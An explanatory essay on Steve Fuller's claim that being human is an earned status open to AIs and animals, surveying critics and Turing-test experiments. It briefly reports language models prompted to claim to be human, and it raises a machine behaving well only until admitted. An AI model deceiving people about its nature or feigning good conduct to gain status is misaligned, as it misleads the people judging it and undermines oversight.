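# Steve Fuller on humanity as a status open to AIs, cyborgs and animals

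## Fuller's claim that being human is a status, not a species

Steve Fuller is a sociologist and philosopher who holds the Auguste Comte Chair in Social Epistemology at the University of Warwick. Since the 1980s he has worked to establish social epistemology, the study of how societies ought to organise the pursuit of knowledge. Since about 2011 much of his writing has been about what it takes to be human. Fuller argues that "human" is a status a being holds among equals, much like "citizen". In his view, a member of *Homo sapiens* may lack that status and a being outside the species may have it. A machine, a person with a radically altered body or an ape could therefore become fully human, with duties as well as rights.

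Fuller developed this view in a trilogy on what he calls "Humanity 2.0", published between 2011 and 2014, and has restated it in essays since. Francis Remedios, a philosopher who reviewed the first volume, says its central idea is that humanity is a collective project in which people resist natural selection through institutions such as Christianity, the university and the state. If humanity is something people build, it makes sense to ask who else could join and whether descent alone is enough to belong.

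Fuller places this project within transhumanism, which he contrasts with posthumanism. He told FUTURES Podcast, in *Dawn of the Transhuman Era w/ Prof. Steve Fuller* (2020), that transhumanism means amplifying the properties that most distinguish people from other animals, such as rationality and control over their surroundings. Posthumanists, in his usage, want to remove the human from the centre of value. According to *Who will recognise Humanity 2.0*, Virtual Futures' report of a talk he gave in 2011, he described their position as a "species egalitarian view" that respects life in general but gives no special weight to the qualities that set people apart. Fuller wants to keep the privileges of being human and extend them to more kinds of being, which is why he speaks of machines and animals becoming human where most writers would speak of robot rights or animal rights.

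### Two claims and a model of citizenship

In 2014 the website Edge asked its contributors which scientific idea was ready for retirement. Fuller (2014), in *Human Being=Homo Sapiens*, nominated the equation in his title. He suggested that membership of *Homo sapiens* is "neither sufficient nor even necessary" for being human, a phrase that contains two claims:

- **Not sufficient:** birth as *Homo sapiens* does not by itself make anyone human.
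- **Not necessary:** a being can be human without having been born *Homo sapiens*.

Neither claim entails the other. The citizens of a slave-owning republic accept that belonging to *Homo sapiens* is not sufficient for being human, but they assume it is necessary. Someone else may hold that everyone born into the species is human and that other beings might be human too. Fuller accepts both claims, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

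Fuller bases his positive account on republican political theory. He told FUTURES Podcast that a republic is a society of equals in which citizenship marks that equality, and that people typically earn citizenship by meeting some standard. In many early city-states the standard was wealth, while modern citizenship tests require such things as literacy. Citizens extend the status to those they are willing to treat as legal equals, who hold rights against one another and owe one another duties. Fuller contrasts this mutual recognition with a status that a monarch grants as a favour. Newcomers have to earn citizenship, and the children of citizens traditionally validate theirs through national service.

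Fuller then asks the reader to imagine a Republic of Humanity whose open-door immigration policy is "ontological rather than geographical", so that migrants cross from one kind of being to another. Members would hold human citizenship, and candidates would gain it by passing his "Turing Test 2.0", which ignores what they are made of.

### The argument from history and biology

Fuller's argument starts from the claim that for most of recorded history, most members of *Homo sapiens* did not qualify as human. They were excluded because of their race, class or gender, not only because they were too young or too disabled. He sees much of social science, as well as the welfare state, as an attempt to extend human status to the whole species.

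Fuller's claim is hard to dispute as a point about legal and political standing, but it is shakier as a point about the word "human". The Roman jurist Gaius, writing in the second century, divided all *homines* (human beings) into the free and the enslaved, so he evidently applied the word to people who had no standing at all.

Fuller's next premise, about what people meant by "humanity" as an ideal, partly answers this. In *Who are 'You' in the Future of Humanity?* (2022), he argues that from its earliest usage the word generally implied educability. Education trained people in how to carry themselves, which the Greeks and Romans judged by self-command and Christians by conduct towards others. The upright ape was the raw material for this training, and often resisted it. Humanity was "something that one transitions into", and Fuller thinks this explains why the humanities were central to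 the university curriculum.

The Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus then gave the human animal its species name in the mid-eighteenth century. According to Fuller, the modern intuition that to be human is to be born *Homo sapiens* took hold only after this. He now calls that view "cishuman". He thinks Linnaeus's term narrowed the idea of humanity more than it widened it.

The last premise comes from biology. Evolutionists have found only differences of degree between the abilities of living things, and few expect to discover genetic material that makes its bearers uniquely human. The Abrahamic religions did draw a sharp line around the species, so Fuller argues that equating human with *Homo sapiens* has a stronger basis in theology than in biology. He thinks anyone who takes evolution seriously should look for a different criterion of humanity, and he finds one in the republican tradition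 of civil rights.

Fuller's historical premises show that equating "human" with Homo sapiens is fairly recent and that people once managed without doing so. They cannot show that the equation is a mistake, because plenty of good legal ideas are recent. The biological premise gives his claim more support. If nothing in the genome confers a special dignity, then ancestry alone is a poor reason to deny human status to a being that has whatever properties matter. This supports the claim that belonging to the species is not necessary for being human, but it gives no comparable reason to take that status away from anyone who already has it.

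Fuller's own criterion, autonomy, also comes in degrees, so the Republic of Humanity would have to choose a cut-off, much as the law sets an age for adulthood. The species boundary is at least easy to apply, since no intermediate populations between *Homo sapiens* and the other apes are alive today.

### Earned rights and rights by birth

In *Political and Legal Prolegomena to an Extended Republic of Humanity, or Transhumanity*, Fuller says that most of the rights of man that the American and French revolutionaries proclaimed were civil rights, meaning an individual's right to count as an equal in a self-governing polity. People earned these rights by showing competence, usually by managing property successfully, which favoured heirs. Modern reformers looked for tests on which inheritance would not matter. Fuller defends even cognitive tests, which many on the left dislike, arguing that they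 opened the polity to people who arrived without wealth but with a detectable capacity to create it.

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 gave every member of *Homo sapiens*, by virtue of species membership, roughly the rights that citizens had previously earned. Fuller sees this as a fusion of two legal traditions. Natural law had protected everyone, but only relative to their natural station, so serfs could rightly revolt against a master who abused his power but not against a kind one. Positive law, the law that polities make for themselves, had treated its subjects as equals, but only within each polity, which Fuller compares to a gated community. Following the historian Samuel Moyn, he credits the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain with combining the universal reach of natural law and the equality of positive law. Fuller admires this achievement, which gave welfare states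 a legal footing and put the burden of proof on anyone who thought distress abroad was a merely local matter.

He also thinks it a "curious hybrid", because it uses a definition of humanity by heredity to justify what were once rewards for achievement. That complaint depends heavily on the word "heredity". Hereditary privilege was objectionable because it ranked people against one another by birth. A right that belongs to everyone born into the species ranks nobody within it, and resembles an inherited privilege only in relation to outsiders such as machines or chimpanzees. So the complaint, if sound, again supports the claim that being born human is not necessary for human status, but adds little to the claim that it is not sufficient.

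American history shows why people have wanted birth as a criterion. In 1857 the Supreme Court ruled in *Dred Scott* that Black Americans could not be citizens. The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, overturned that ruling by granting citizenship to nearly everyone born in the country. Fuller presents the United States as the republic that exceeded the hopes of republican theorists, but it was birthright citizenship that remedied its citizens' refusal to recognise their equals.

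### Were the excluded already entitled?

Fuller's historical premise is that most of the species did not enjoy human standing. This fits two descriptions of a planter in 1800 who refuses to treat an enslaved woman as human. Either she was human all along and he wronged her by denying it, or she was not yet human because nobody with the power to admit her had done so. Fuller's conclusion that belonging to the species is not sufficient for being human requires something closer to the second description. His argument is most open to objection where it moves from "others did not treat her as human" to "she was not yet human", since the obvious explanation of why it was wrong to exclude her is that she was already entitled to human standing.

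Fuller plainly thinks something went wrong, since he calls race, class and gender a "trinity of shame". In the 2022 essay he expects readers to take the long record of exclusion as a moral indictment of *Homo sapiens*, but suggests that it instead reveals how vague a predicate "human" has always been. This reading does not help much, because a vague word has borderline cases, and an adult who speaks, plans, works and raises children is not one of them on any criterion that Fuller himself favours.

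Fuller has a better reply in *The metaphysical standing of the human* (2019), where he discusses Mary Wollstonecraft's 1792 defence of women's equality. As he reads her, Wollstonecraft argued that women already met the standard for civil rights that men met, and that including women would raise it for everybody. Fuller concludes that on her argument women are "intrinsically entitled" to these rights, and that men who exclude them fail to become fully human themselves. He makes the same point in the *Prolegomena*, where he takes the myth of Narcissus as a warning against rejecting in others the qualities we prize in ourselves. His example is the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who held a Harvard doctorate, matched the standards of white academics, and met with suspicion because of it.

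This lets Fuller condemn the planter for failing to see that the woman met the standard. But it changes his theory, because if a being can meet the standard before anyone recognises it, then recognition only acknowledges a status the being already has, and the citizens of the republic can be wrong about who belongs. This is hard to reconcile with other things Fuller says. He writes in the Edge essay that the members of a society determine the criteria for joining it, and in 2022 he describes an "antirealist" outlook on which no principles of judgement exist until somebody sets them. On that outlook, a founding generation that set a standard only men could pass would have made no mistake.

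Wollstonecraft's argument also protects only those who already qualify. It leaves out people who don't qualify because they were excluded, such as a child whom the law barred from learning to read. Fuller holds that a welfare state owes help to all those "capable of being rendered 'human'", and he reads compulsory schooling and childhood vaccination as early instances of this obligation, a kind of "uplift" for *Homo sapiens*. This answer is attractive, but a being that is not yet a citizen of the republic has no citizen's rights, so the duty to educate it must rest on something it already has, presumably its potential. If potential can support so strong a claim, then a good part of the case for entitlement by birth still stands, at least for every child who could learn.

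### Infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities

Infants cannot manage property, pass a test or owe anyone a duty. In both the Edge essay and the *Prolegomena*, Fuller treats immunity from bodily harm as a right of dependants, gives children and disabled people as examples, and distinguishes this right from those of self-determining citizens. On his usage, then, an infant does not yet have human status.

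That need not mean that an infant counts for nothing. A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake, and someone can have moral status without human status, or the reverse. Most infants also clearly fit into Fuller's scheme as candidates for human status. He compares candidacy to the accession of new states to the European Union, which involves a period of preparation and then integration in stages. Ordinary law similarly protects children now and gives them the vote later.

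Severe and permanent cognitive disability is a harder case, because there may be no later stage. Fuller tends to treat incapacity as something to overcome. He criticises the philosophers Michael Tooley and Peter Singer for judging a being's claim to life "on the spot", by its natural potential, without asking what technology could add. His example is a child with genetic blindness who might gain sight artificially. This is a good point when an intervention exists, but without one the person remains a dependant. Artificial potential also has no clear limit. If future enhancements count, the same reasoning applies as readily to a dolphin as to a disabled adult, a consequence Fuller would welcome but the adult's family might not.

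Their objection can hold even if disabled people would be treated well. The Philosophical Salon's *How do we define what is human and what is not?* defends the idea that being human matters in itself, and cites advocates, including the philosophers Eva Feder Kittay and Hilde Lindemann, for the view that people with serious cognitive disabilities have undiminished moral standing. Fuller could grant them that moral standing and still withhold political standing. A disabled adult would then lose the guarantee that the 1948 Declaration provides without anyone having to decide whether that person is one of us. In a republic of peers, someone would have to decide, and the resulting protection comes close to the status "of grace" that Fuller wanted republican citizenship to replace.

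### Birth as sufficient but not necessary

Daryl Wennemann, a philosopher at Fontbonne University, accepts one of Fuller's claims and rejects the other. In *Will the Posthuman Age be Postmoral?*, Wennemann (2013) distinguishes "humanB", or biological humanity, from "humanM", or moral humanity, which he equates with personhood. He argues that all humanB beings are humanM because they are "beings of a kind that are capable of agency". The converse does not follow, because a person who is not biologically human is conceptually possible: the idea involves no contradiction. Wennemann thinks nobody knows whether such a person is really possible, given the laws of nature, because nobody knows exactly how consciousness arises from the brain or whether a computer could reproduce it.

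The phrase "of a kind" extends personhood to infants and disabled people because of the sort of being they are, whatever they can do individually. In the *Prolegomena* Fuller calls this a "deft logical manoeuvre" that secures personhood for every member of the species, including potential members, while keeping the standard high for everyone else. He does not say there what is wrong with it. One difficulty is that defenders of the argument have to explain why an individual should gain standing from a capacity that its relatives have but it lacks. In *In defence of sentient rights*, the political theorist Alasdair Cochrane (2026) makes a related objection to every view of this type, arguing that species membership, like eye colour, is a biological fact with no fundamental moral importance.

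Cochrane criticizes Raffael Fasel, a legal scholar at Cambridge who gives practical reasons for assigning rights by group. Fasel sorts theories of fundamental rights into "meritocratic" ones, which look at each individual's capacities, and "aristocratic" ones, which reserve rights for the human species. These labels match Fuller's history almost exactly. In Fasel's view, meritocratic theories endanger anyone who scores badly. Cochrane illustrates the worry with moral agency. If a legal system made fundamental rights depend on it, young infants and severely cognitively disabled people would be left without their protection.

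Fasel (2025), in *Robot Rights without Human Frights*, extends this to AI, particularly intelligent robots. He considers the fear that robot rights would erode human rights justified, and he attributes the threat to basing AI entitlements on individual characteristics. If a court asks whether a particular robot reasons well enough to hold rights, someone could ask the same about a patient. Fasel proposes basing any legal rights or personhood for AI on "quasi-species" instead. In a 2023 talk of the same title, he defined a quasi-species as a group that cannot be further subdivided, whose members lack a biological species but resemble each other more than they resemble members of other groups.

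Fasel objects that meritocratic theories give more and stronger rights to beings with greater capacities. Fuller's republic avoids this part of the criticism because everyone who passes its test is an equal, but it still excludes those who fail. Cochrane would replace both tests and species with sentience, the capacity to experience one's life, a criterion that covers nearly every living member of *Homo sapiens* and many animals. Fasel (2026), in *A Defence of the Species Membership Approach*, replies that this still leaves out some human beings, and he doubts that sentience is all-or-nothing, as a foundation for equality must be. Cochrane accepts the exclusion of people who have permanently lost all consciousness, but argues that they are few and that other considerations would protect them.

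The quasi-species also raises problems. Manufacturers revise robots constantly, and whether two models are similar enough to form one group depends on which similarities a court chooses to count. Fuller could also object in principle, because a robot that holds rights through its group hasn't had to prove anything or take on any duties, and he denies that this kind of dependency is citizenship. He could avoid endangering anyone born *Homo sapiens* by adopting Wennemann's asymmetry, which admits humans by birth and requires everyone else to pass a test. Most people who worry about infants and disabled adults could accept that double standard. Fuller would find it harder to accept, since origin would still decide who has to take the test.

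## How a machine could qualify as human

Fuller models his entry test on the one that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to be worth discussing, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and tries to tell which is which. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably do so. Turing also predicted that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. People often quote those figures as the threshold for passing, but according to *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on imitation games with language models, they come from the prediction, which is separate from the test.

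The test attracts Fuller because it ignores what the candidate is made of. In his 2022 essay, he says that Turing's version selected the computer out from the human, whereas Turing Test 2.0 would "select in" any being that meets the criteria. This is a little unfair to Turing, who also meant a pass to count in the machine's favour. The two tests differ more in what a candidate has to do. A machine passes Turing's test when judges mistake it for a person, but it could pass Fuller's while obviously being a machine, by meeting a standard for living among equals. Fuller mentions the film *Blade Runner*, in which the police use a "Voight-Kampff test" to detect artificial people called replicants, and he hopes for a world where all the replicants pass.

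### The steps of admission

The existing members of humanity set the criteria. Fuller has not published a list, but he suggests starting with the human qualities that people have long seen in animals and machines, which he thinks critics dismiss too easily. His clearest criterion is autonomy, which the *Prolegomena* defines as the "capacity for self-assertion against a countervailing force". A being with this capacity changes its surroundings as well as adapting to them. The 2022 essay adds, in the spirit of Kant, that the judges must trust their principles enough to judge on behalf of every being they identify with, and must accept the consequences.

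The members then apply these criteria to the candidate, regardless of what it is made of. A promising candidate that falls short could get help from what Fuller calls "Welfare State 2.0".

Admission would follow the European Union's procedure for new members. Fuller describes a pre-accession period in which the Union monitors a country's political and economic stability and its treatment of its citizens. Integration then begins with free movement for students and workers, followed by harmonised laws and transfers of revenue from established members. He does not say what these stages would be for a machine. A machine could plausibly start with years of supervised work, then gain the right to own property and sign contracts, and receive political rights last.

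This part of the scheme is more persuasive than the word "test" suggests, because it bases admission on years of observed conduct. But a country applying to join the EU governs itself and can leave the negotiations, while a machine owned by a company can do neither. The EU also has most of its leverage before a country joins. Fuller wrote in 2014 that the process had worked so far. Since then, EU institutions have spent years in dispute with Hungary over the independence of its courts, and the treaties contain no procedure for expelling a member. A republic that admitted machines would want to decide beforehand how to deal with any that behaved well only until they were admitted.

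### Narcissus as a judge

Fuller expects the judges to be biased, which would make even good criteria of little use. He explains the bias through Ovid's story of Narcissus and Echo. A jealous goddess condemns the nymph Echo to repeat the last words of whoever speaks to her. Echo falls in love with Narcissus, who runs away when he hears his own words repeated and is then cursed to fall in love with his reflection. Fuller argues that a narcissist could never administer the Turing Test fairly. Such a judge would treat every similarity between himself and the candidate as a hidden difference that called for more questions. He would also tell himself that he could have programmed the thing, to which Fuller replies that the judge could have said what the candidate said, but did not.

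Fuller's remedy is anthropomorphism, which most scientists regard as a mistake. In his version, taken from the nineteenth-century theologian Ludwig Feuerbach, we should attribute the qualities we most value in ourselves to others who show signs of having them. An anthropomorphic judge takes a stranger's sensible remark as a friendly gesture, while a narcissist takes it as a threat or a superfluous copy.

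The myth is an imperfect comparison because its readers already know what a judge would have to find out. They know that Echo was a witty nymph before the curse and still has feelings, so they can see that Narcissus is wrong about her. Someone who doubts that a chatbot could be an equal suspects that it repeats human language without having a mind. Anthropomorphism is a mistake if that suspicion is right, though not otherwise, and people make this mistake easily. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, warn that companion AIs can exploit people's social instincts by encouraging emotional bonds. A fair judge would have to guard against this kind of error as well as the one that worries Fuller.

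Fuller also wants a legal safeguard, which he calls "Privacy 2.0". It would show judges a candidate's track record but hide the candidate's material origin, much as some orchestras audition players behind a screen. He points out that the term "legal person" goes back to the *persona*, an actor's mask, and that the law already considers only the properties of a person that are relevant to the case. He accepts that governments may mine data to predict who is likely to commit a crime, but he objects to depriving the accused of a defence by claiming that the crime was "in their nature", since this stops them from giving their own account of what they did.

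For a machine, though, origin can be relevant evidence. The screen at an audition works because a violinist's sex doesn't affect the sound. But how a developer trained a machine, and who can still alter it, affect whether its past conduct is a guide to its future conduct. A company could update the system the day after its hearing, and the good record would then be that of an earlier version. One solution would be to hide what a candidate is made of but disclose who controls it. Even then, a judge could ask the candidate what it was, and an honest machine would have to reveal that it was a machine or decline to answer.

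### Programmed machines and brought-up children

Fuller doubts that being programmed should disqualify a machine, though a common objection is that such a machine only reflects its maker. He concedes that, for the foreseeable future, someone will have programmed any android that applies for human status, and that the programmer could even serve as its interrogator. But he compares this to parenthood. Parents have always shaped their children in their own image, however imperfectly, and well-raised children acquire a sense of their own worth comparable to their parents', while knowing that others brought them into existence. Fuller thinks the future "looks bright" for androids that acquire a sense of self through long interaction with their creators, provided that the androids sometimes surprise and even teach their creators.

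The comparison answers the objection as it stands, because nobody would be autonomous if being shaped by others ruled out autonomy. But parents lose control of their children, and the law ends their authority at a fixed age, whereas a company can keep retraining a machine for as long as it owns it. Republican thinkers have traditionally regarded anyone at another's mercy as unfree, even if the master is kind, so on Fuller's own principles a machine would probably need to be free of its owner before it could be a citizen. He does not say who would release it, or why a company would give up a valuable product that had not yet passed.

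Fuller's example of a machine that might qualify as human is BINA48, which he calls "a potential case in point". It is an android with a head and shoulders on a frame, and it speaks its answers to typed questions. Its promoter, the lawyer Martine Rothblatt, based it on her wife, Bina, and works through the Terasem Movement to cultivate what she calls "cyberconsciousness". BINA48 is meant to store what it learns and reuse it in increasingly creative ways until it develops a style of being in the world, or "beme". Fuller talked with the android in about its fourth year and found it insightful but rambling, like "a pub philosopher functioning slightly over the limit", because it had trouble judging when an answer was long enough. His account is one person's impression of how well BINA48 talks, and it doesn't address whether the android can direct its own life.

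### Language models and Turing's original test

Language models have since gone much further in conversation. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen asked interrogators to hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time, then pick the person. When Jones and Bergen had instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, interrogators picked it 73% of the time, far more often than they picked the real person. Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same kind of instruction, scored 56%. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23%, and GPT-4o without a persona scored 21%. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen 2026), the journal version, reports that three systems reached at least 50% when suitably prompted, and concludes that current AI can imitate people effectively "in short interactions".

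A later experiment used longer conversations and a different language, Finnish. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to struggle because Finnish has less training data than English and its colloquial form differs markedly from the written one. Thirty-six participants questioned a person and the model in games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. In their final verdicts 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided, about what guessing would produce. In 23 exchanges judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and they were right in only two and wrong in 15. The sample is too small to rule out a modest ability to tell the model from the person, but doing so was clearly not easy.

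Speech has been harder to imitate. In *Human or Machine?*, a test of spoken dialogue published in February 2026, judges took the most successful system for a human 38% of the time, compared with 87% for human English speakers and 70% for human Chinese speakers.

Segersven and Henttonen suggest reading the Turing test as a measure of "credible membership in a particular social world", which seems closer to Fuller's idea of citizenship than to a test of intelligence. But earlier imitation games in their field give us a good reason not to grant citizenship this way. Second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns, so a republic that tested for the ability to pass might admit a chatbot and turn away some of its own citizens. Fuller's test would have to measure something other than resemblance to the people who set it.

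### Does a pass show autonomy or a capacity for duties?

Fuller requires a citizen to direct its own life and to owe duties to others, and a short conversation is poor evidence of either. Jones himself, quoted in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, calls the Turing test "a game about lying for the models". In the Finnish experiment, ChatGPT wrote its own role instructions at the researchers' request, including an instruction to say it was human if anyone asked. Its skill at passing as human is impressive, but a republic would probably not look for that skill in a new member.

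The models were also lying because somebody had asked them to, which is nearly the opposite of self-assertion against a countervailing force. A machine would provide better evidence if it refused an instruction for reasons it could defend, kept a promise for months despite having something to gain by breaking it, or made amends for harm it had caused. The accession period could provide such evidence, and Fuller allows that judges must decide how many questions to ask and what kind. They would still have to decide whether a refusal expressed the machine's own reasons or its developer's training. Given his comparison with children, Fuller might say that values can come from training and still be the machine's own.

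This is the double standard discussed earlier, because people become citizens without having to prove that they keep promises. But judges know a lot about how people generally behave and what deters them, and they have no comparable experience of a new kind of machine.

### A machine that suffers and a machine that passes

None of this settles whether a machine has moral status. If the capacity to suffer is enough to give a being moral status, there are four cases:

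| | Passes Turing Test 2.0 | Does not pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Can suffer** | A citizen with rights and duties, whose pain also matters for its own sake | Not a citizen, but others owe it protection from cruelty |
| **Cannot suffer** | A citizen with rights and duties that nobody can hurt | A tool |

Fuller's theory allows for a citizen that cannot suffer. In the *Prolegomena* he asks whether a being capable of art, science and culture might be eligible for human rights even without the bodily needs of *Homo sapiens*. On his view, rights exist mainly to protect what citizens do. Penalties work on people because people mind them, so the duties of a machine that cannot suffer would be harder to enforce. Such a machine might still mind losing its property or its licence to work if these served its projects. Some philosophers would say that having projects gives it interests, and so moral status,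 even if it feels nothing. If it minded nothing, it is hard to see what its rights would protect.

Current disputes about AI welfare mostly concern machines that might suffer but have passed no test of citizenship. Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them from November 2026. The ban covers only extreme cases, and Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), he also thinks protecting their welfare is "very dangerous", because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control.

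Anthropic's concern here is possible suffering, and Suleyman's is mainly control. Fuller would want to know whether Claude could have duties to anyone, and neither position depends on that. He would probably regard the ban as protection for a dependant. That would not make the ban a bad policy, because a being can be worth protecting from cruelty even if it has no duties.

### Conferred personhood and the case against it

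Leibo and colleagues, who work mainly at Google DeepMind, agree with Fuller that a community confers personhood and that it does not depend on what the candidate is made of. They describe personhood as a bundle of obligations that an entity owes to others and that others owe to it, and they think communities can grant some of these without the rest. Under maritime law, for example, a ship has liabilities, so a court can arrest it and sell it to pay for harm it has caused, which helps when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. In 2017 New Zealand granted legal personhood, mainly in the form of protections, to the Whanganui River, which the local Māori regard as an ancestor and have a duty to look after.

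An AI that earned enough to pay for its own servers could keep running after its owner died. If it then did harm, Leibo and colleagues suggest, a court could seize its funds as it would seize a ship, without giving the AI a vote or deciding whether it was conscious. Fuller's republic, by contrast, offers the full set of rights and duties to any being that meets its criteria. Leibo and colleagues refuse to state criteria because they consider personhood a collective choice that no fact about the AI can determine.

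Their approach is more useful for the ownerless AI, since a court need not wait until the machine is anyone's equal. It is less useful for a machine that deserves recognition but does not get it. If personhood is whatever status a community finds it useful to confer, a community that refuses to confer it may have chosen badly, but it has not overlooked anything about the machine. Fuller's reading of Wollstonecraft does allow the objection that the community has overlooked something about the machine.

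The computer scientist Joanna Bryson rejects the whole idea in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, a letter she posted on her blog in May 2026. She holds that nobody can build an artefact that is a human's peer, so giving any artefact legal personhood would break justice and democracy. She only states this impossibility in the letter and leaves the detailed argument to her papers. Fuller would presumably see her view as another case of judging a being by its origin.

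Bryson's second, independent argument is that anything a company can manufacture and quickly replicate would, if given responsibility, become "just a vector of power for capital". An owner who could manufacture citizens could make enough of them to form a majority. This would be a danger however well the machines performed on Fuller's test, and it is the most serious difficulty for his proposal as it stands, because his criteria do not require a candidate to be independent of its maker. The lawyer John Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, likewise expects AI personhood to shield AI companies from liability and entrench their political power. Idaho and Utah already bar AI personhood by statute, and Ehrett quotes Ohio's House Bill 469, which would do the same.

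### Fuller on generative AI

In his part of the joint article *AI and the future of humanity* (Peters, Jackson and colleagues, 2023), Fuller assessed an interview that a former student had conducted with ChatGPT's version of him. He judged the result to be "me on autopilot", and said that as a student paper it would have earned a high mark, but not one reserved for genius. He concluded that people should give up their "substrate bias", the preference for carbon over silicon, and "raise their game". He thought that judges who did not know such a system was a machine might well let it pass as human, because they normally settle for much less from people.

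He also discussed an endless artificial conversation between the philosopher Slavoj Žižek and the film director Werner Herzog, which recombines things the two men have said. Fuller remarked that if Žižek sued, it would be to protect his brand and not his humanity. Fuller does not hold it heavily against a machine that it recombines human material, because he believes most original human work is also a new combination of what was already conceivable. In the same article, he hoped that AIs might outgrow their makers' biases, as children can learn from their parents without repeating their mistakes.

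In November 2025, in Futures Podcast's *Thinking Through the Machine w/ Prof. Steve Fuller*, Fuller said that generative AI uses data that is "our own stuff", so it is not "some foreign entity" that threatens to eat our minds. He said its results surprise people partly because they have never properly read what they have written. He estimated that about 80% of academic publications go more or less uncited or unread, and said that an AI that searched them without academic prejudices could find answers nobody had noticed.

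Fuller does not appear to have judged that any existing system qualifies for human citizenship. He came closest when he described BINA48 as a potential case. He has also remarked that judges might let ChatGPT pass, but he was referring to a blind comparison with ordinary human performance, not to a capacity for duties. In the 2025 interview he presents AI mainly as a way for people to make better use of their own knowledge, and does not discuss it as a possible fellow citizen.

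## Animals: raising them to citizenship or protecting them

In the *Prolegomena*, Fuller contrasts campaigners for machine rights, who usually hope to build machines that match human achievements and live among people, with campaigners for animal rights, who more often ask people to leave animals alone. He thinks the animal campaigners are wasting a good case, because they can show that primates and aquatic mammals are capable of "mental time travel", or setting a long-term goal and pursuing it despite distractions. He accepts this as a sign of the autonomy that republics have traditionally required of citizens.

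Yet the campaigners ask only for protection. In December 2013 the American lawyer Steven Wise went to court in New York to claim a right to bodily liberty for four captive chimpanzees. He proposed moving them from their cages to a sanctuary where they could live with other chimpanzees. Fuller calls this kind of proposal "separate but equal", after the doctrine that American courts once used to justify racial segregation. He argues that if these animals are as clever as their advocates say, they should want closer ties with people, and people should be looking for ways to communicate with them. He also objects that the animals would owe people nothing in return, and so doubts that the advocates are sincere when they talk about rights.

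The comparison with segregation is unfair in one respect. Segregation wronged people who wanted to use the same schools and trains as everyone else. Some chimpanzees raised by people prefer human company, but wild ones generally avoid it, and intelligence alone doesn't make an animal sociable towards another species.

### Uplift and Welfare State 2.0

Fuller's alternative is uplift, a term he takes from the science fiction writer David Brin. It means enhancing animals until they can deal with humans as equals, which would be a task for Welfare State 2.0. Fuller mentions behaviour modification, gene therapy and prosthetics such as translation devices, and he allows that people might learn animal languages too. In the Edge essay, he proposes giving priority to "cognitively privileged creatures", so apes and dolphins would presumably come long before chickens.

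Fuller adds civil rights laws to his earlier examples of uplift, which were compulsory schooling and childhood vaccination. Civil rights laws removed barriers, but they also compelled disadvantaged people to attend school, undergo medical treatment and take jobs, all of which took them out of their comfort zones. He complains that Peter Singer and his followers want to liberate animals without changing them.

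Vaccination is a weak precedent for uplift, because it protects a child or a dog from disease without changing what kind of being it is. Schooling is closer, since it changes what people can do and what they want. But schools develop abilities that nearly all children have, whereas no ape has gained a human command of grammar despite decades of sign language teaching. Geneticists would probably have to alter embryos to give chimpanzees that ability, so uplift would produce new, cleverer chimpanzees without helping those already in cages.

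### Hohfeld's four elements

Fuller puts his complaint about duties in terms of the legal theory of Wesley Hohfeld, a Yale law professor who died in 1918. Hohfeld argued that lawyers use the word "right" for four different things, each of which puts somebody else in a matching position:

| Element | What the holder has | The other party's position | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | Someone else must do something, or refrain from it | A duty | Your neighbour must stay off your land |
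| **Privilege** | The holder has no duty to refrain from an act | No claim that the holder refrain | You may walk across your own land |
| **Power** | The holder can change legal relations | A liability to have them changed | You can sell the land |
| **Immunity** | Someone else cannot change the holder's legal position | A disability, meaning a lack of power | Your neighbour cannot sell your land |

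According to Fuller, Wise's defence of animal rights relies on immunity alone, which is only a quarter of the concept of a right. It leaves out power and privilege, which Fuller describes as "outright self-assertion". Wise presented this limited right as a first step towards broader rights. Fuller doubts that much would follow, and expects a patchwork of protected species that he calls "an ecological version of Apartheid".

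Wise agreed that he was seeking an immunity. In *A New York Appellate Court Takes a First Swing at Chimpanzee Personhood* (2017), he argues that a chimpanzee's inability to bear duties is therefore irrelevant.

Fuller's summary of Hohfeld is loose. He describes immunity as protection against others altering "your constitution" without your consent, but Hohfeld's immunity protects a legal position, not a body. A law against beating chimpanzees gives them a claim, which is the one element of Hohfeld's scheme that Fuller doesn't name, although Hohfeld considered it a right in the strictest sense. A claim always comes with a duty on someone else, in this case the chimpanzee's keeper, and nothing in Hohfeld's scheme requires the chimpanzee to owe anything in return.

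### Will theories and interest theories

Fuller's deeper disagreement with the animal advocates is about what rights are for. On a will theory, such as that of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a right gives its holder control over another person's duty. A tenant whose landlord must repair the boiler can insist on the repair, sue for it or let the matter drop. On an interest theory, the tenant has the right because her interest in a warm home is important enough to put the landlord under a duty. A chimpanzee cannot waive or enforce a duty, so it has no rights on a strict will theory, though it can have many on an interest theory.

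Fuller favours the will theory, which he says treats rights as a means of self-assertion, including a "right to be wrong". He says interest theorists instead treat the self like a plot of land with a boundary to guard. His main objection is that they infer what is good for a being from what has helped it flourish in the past, and so limit in advance what it could become. He thinks advocates of sanctuaries mistake an animal's comfort zone for its biological interests.

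This warning is reasonable, since a captive animal might enjoy things that no wild one has tried. But an interest theorist can accept it by counting new experiences among the animal's interests. The will theory has a problem too, since in its strict form infants have no rights either.

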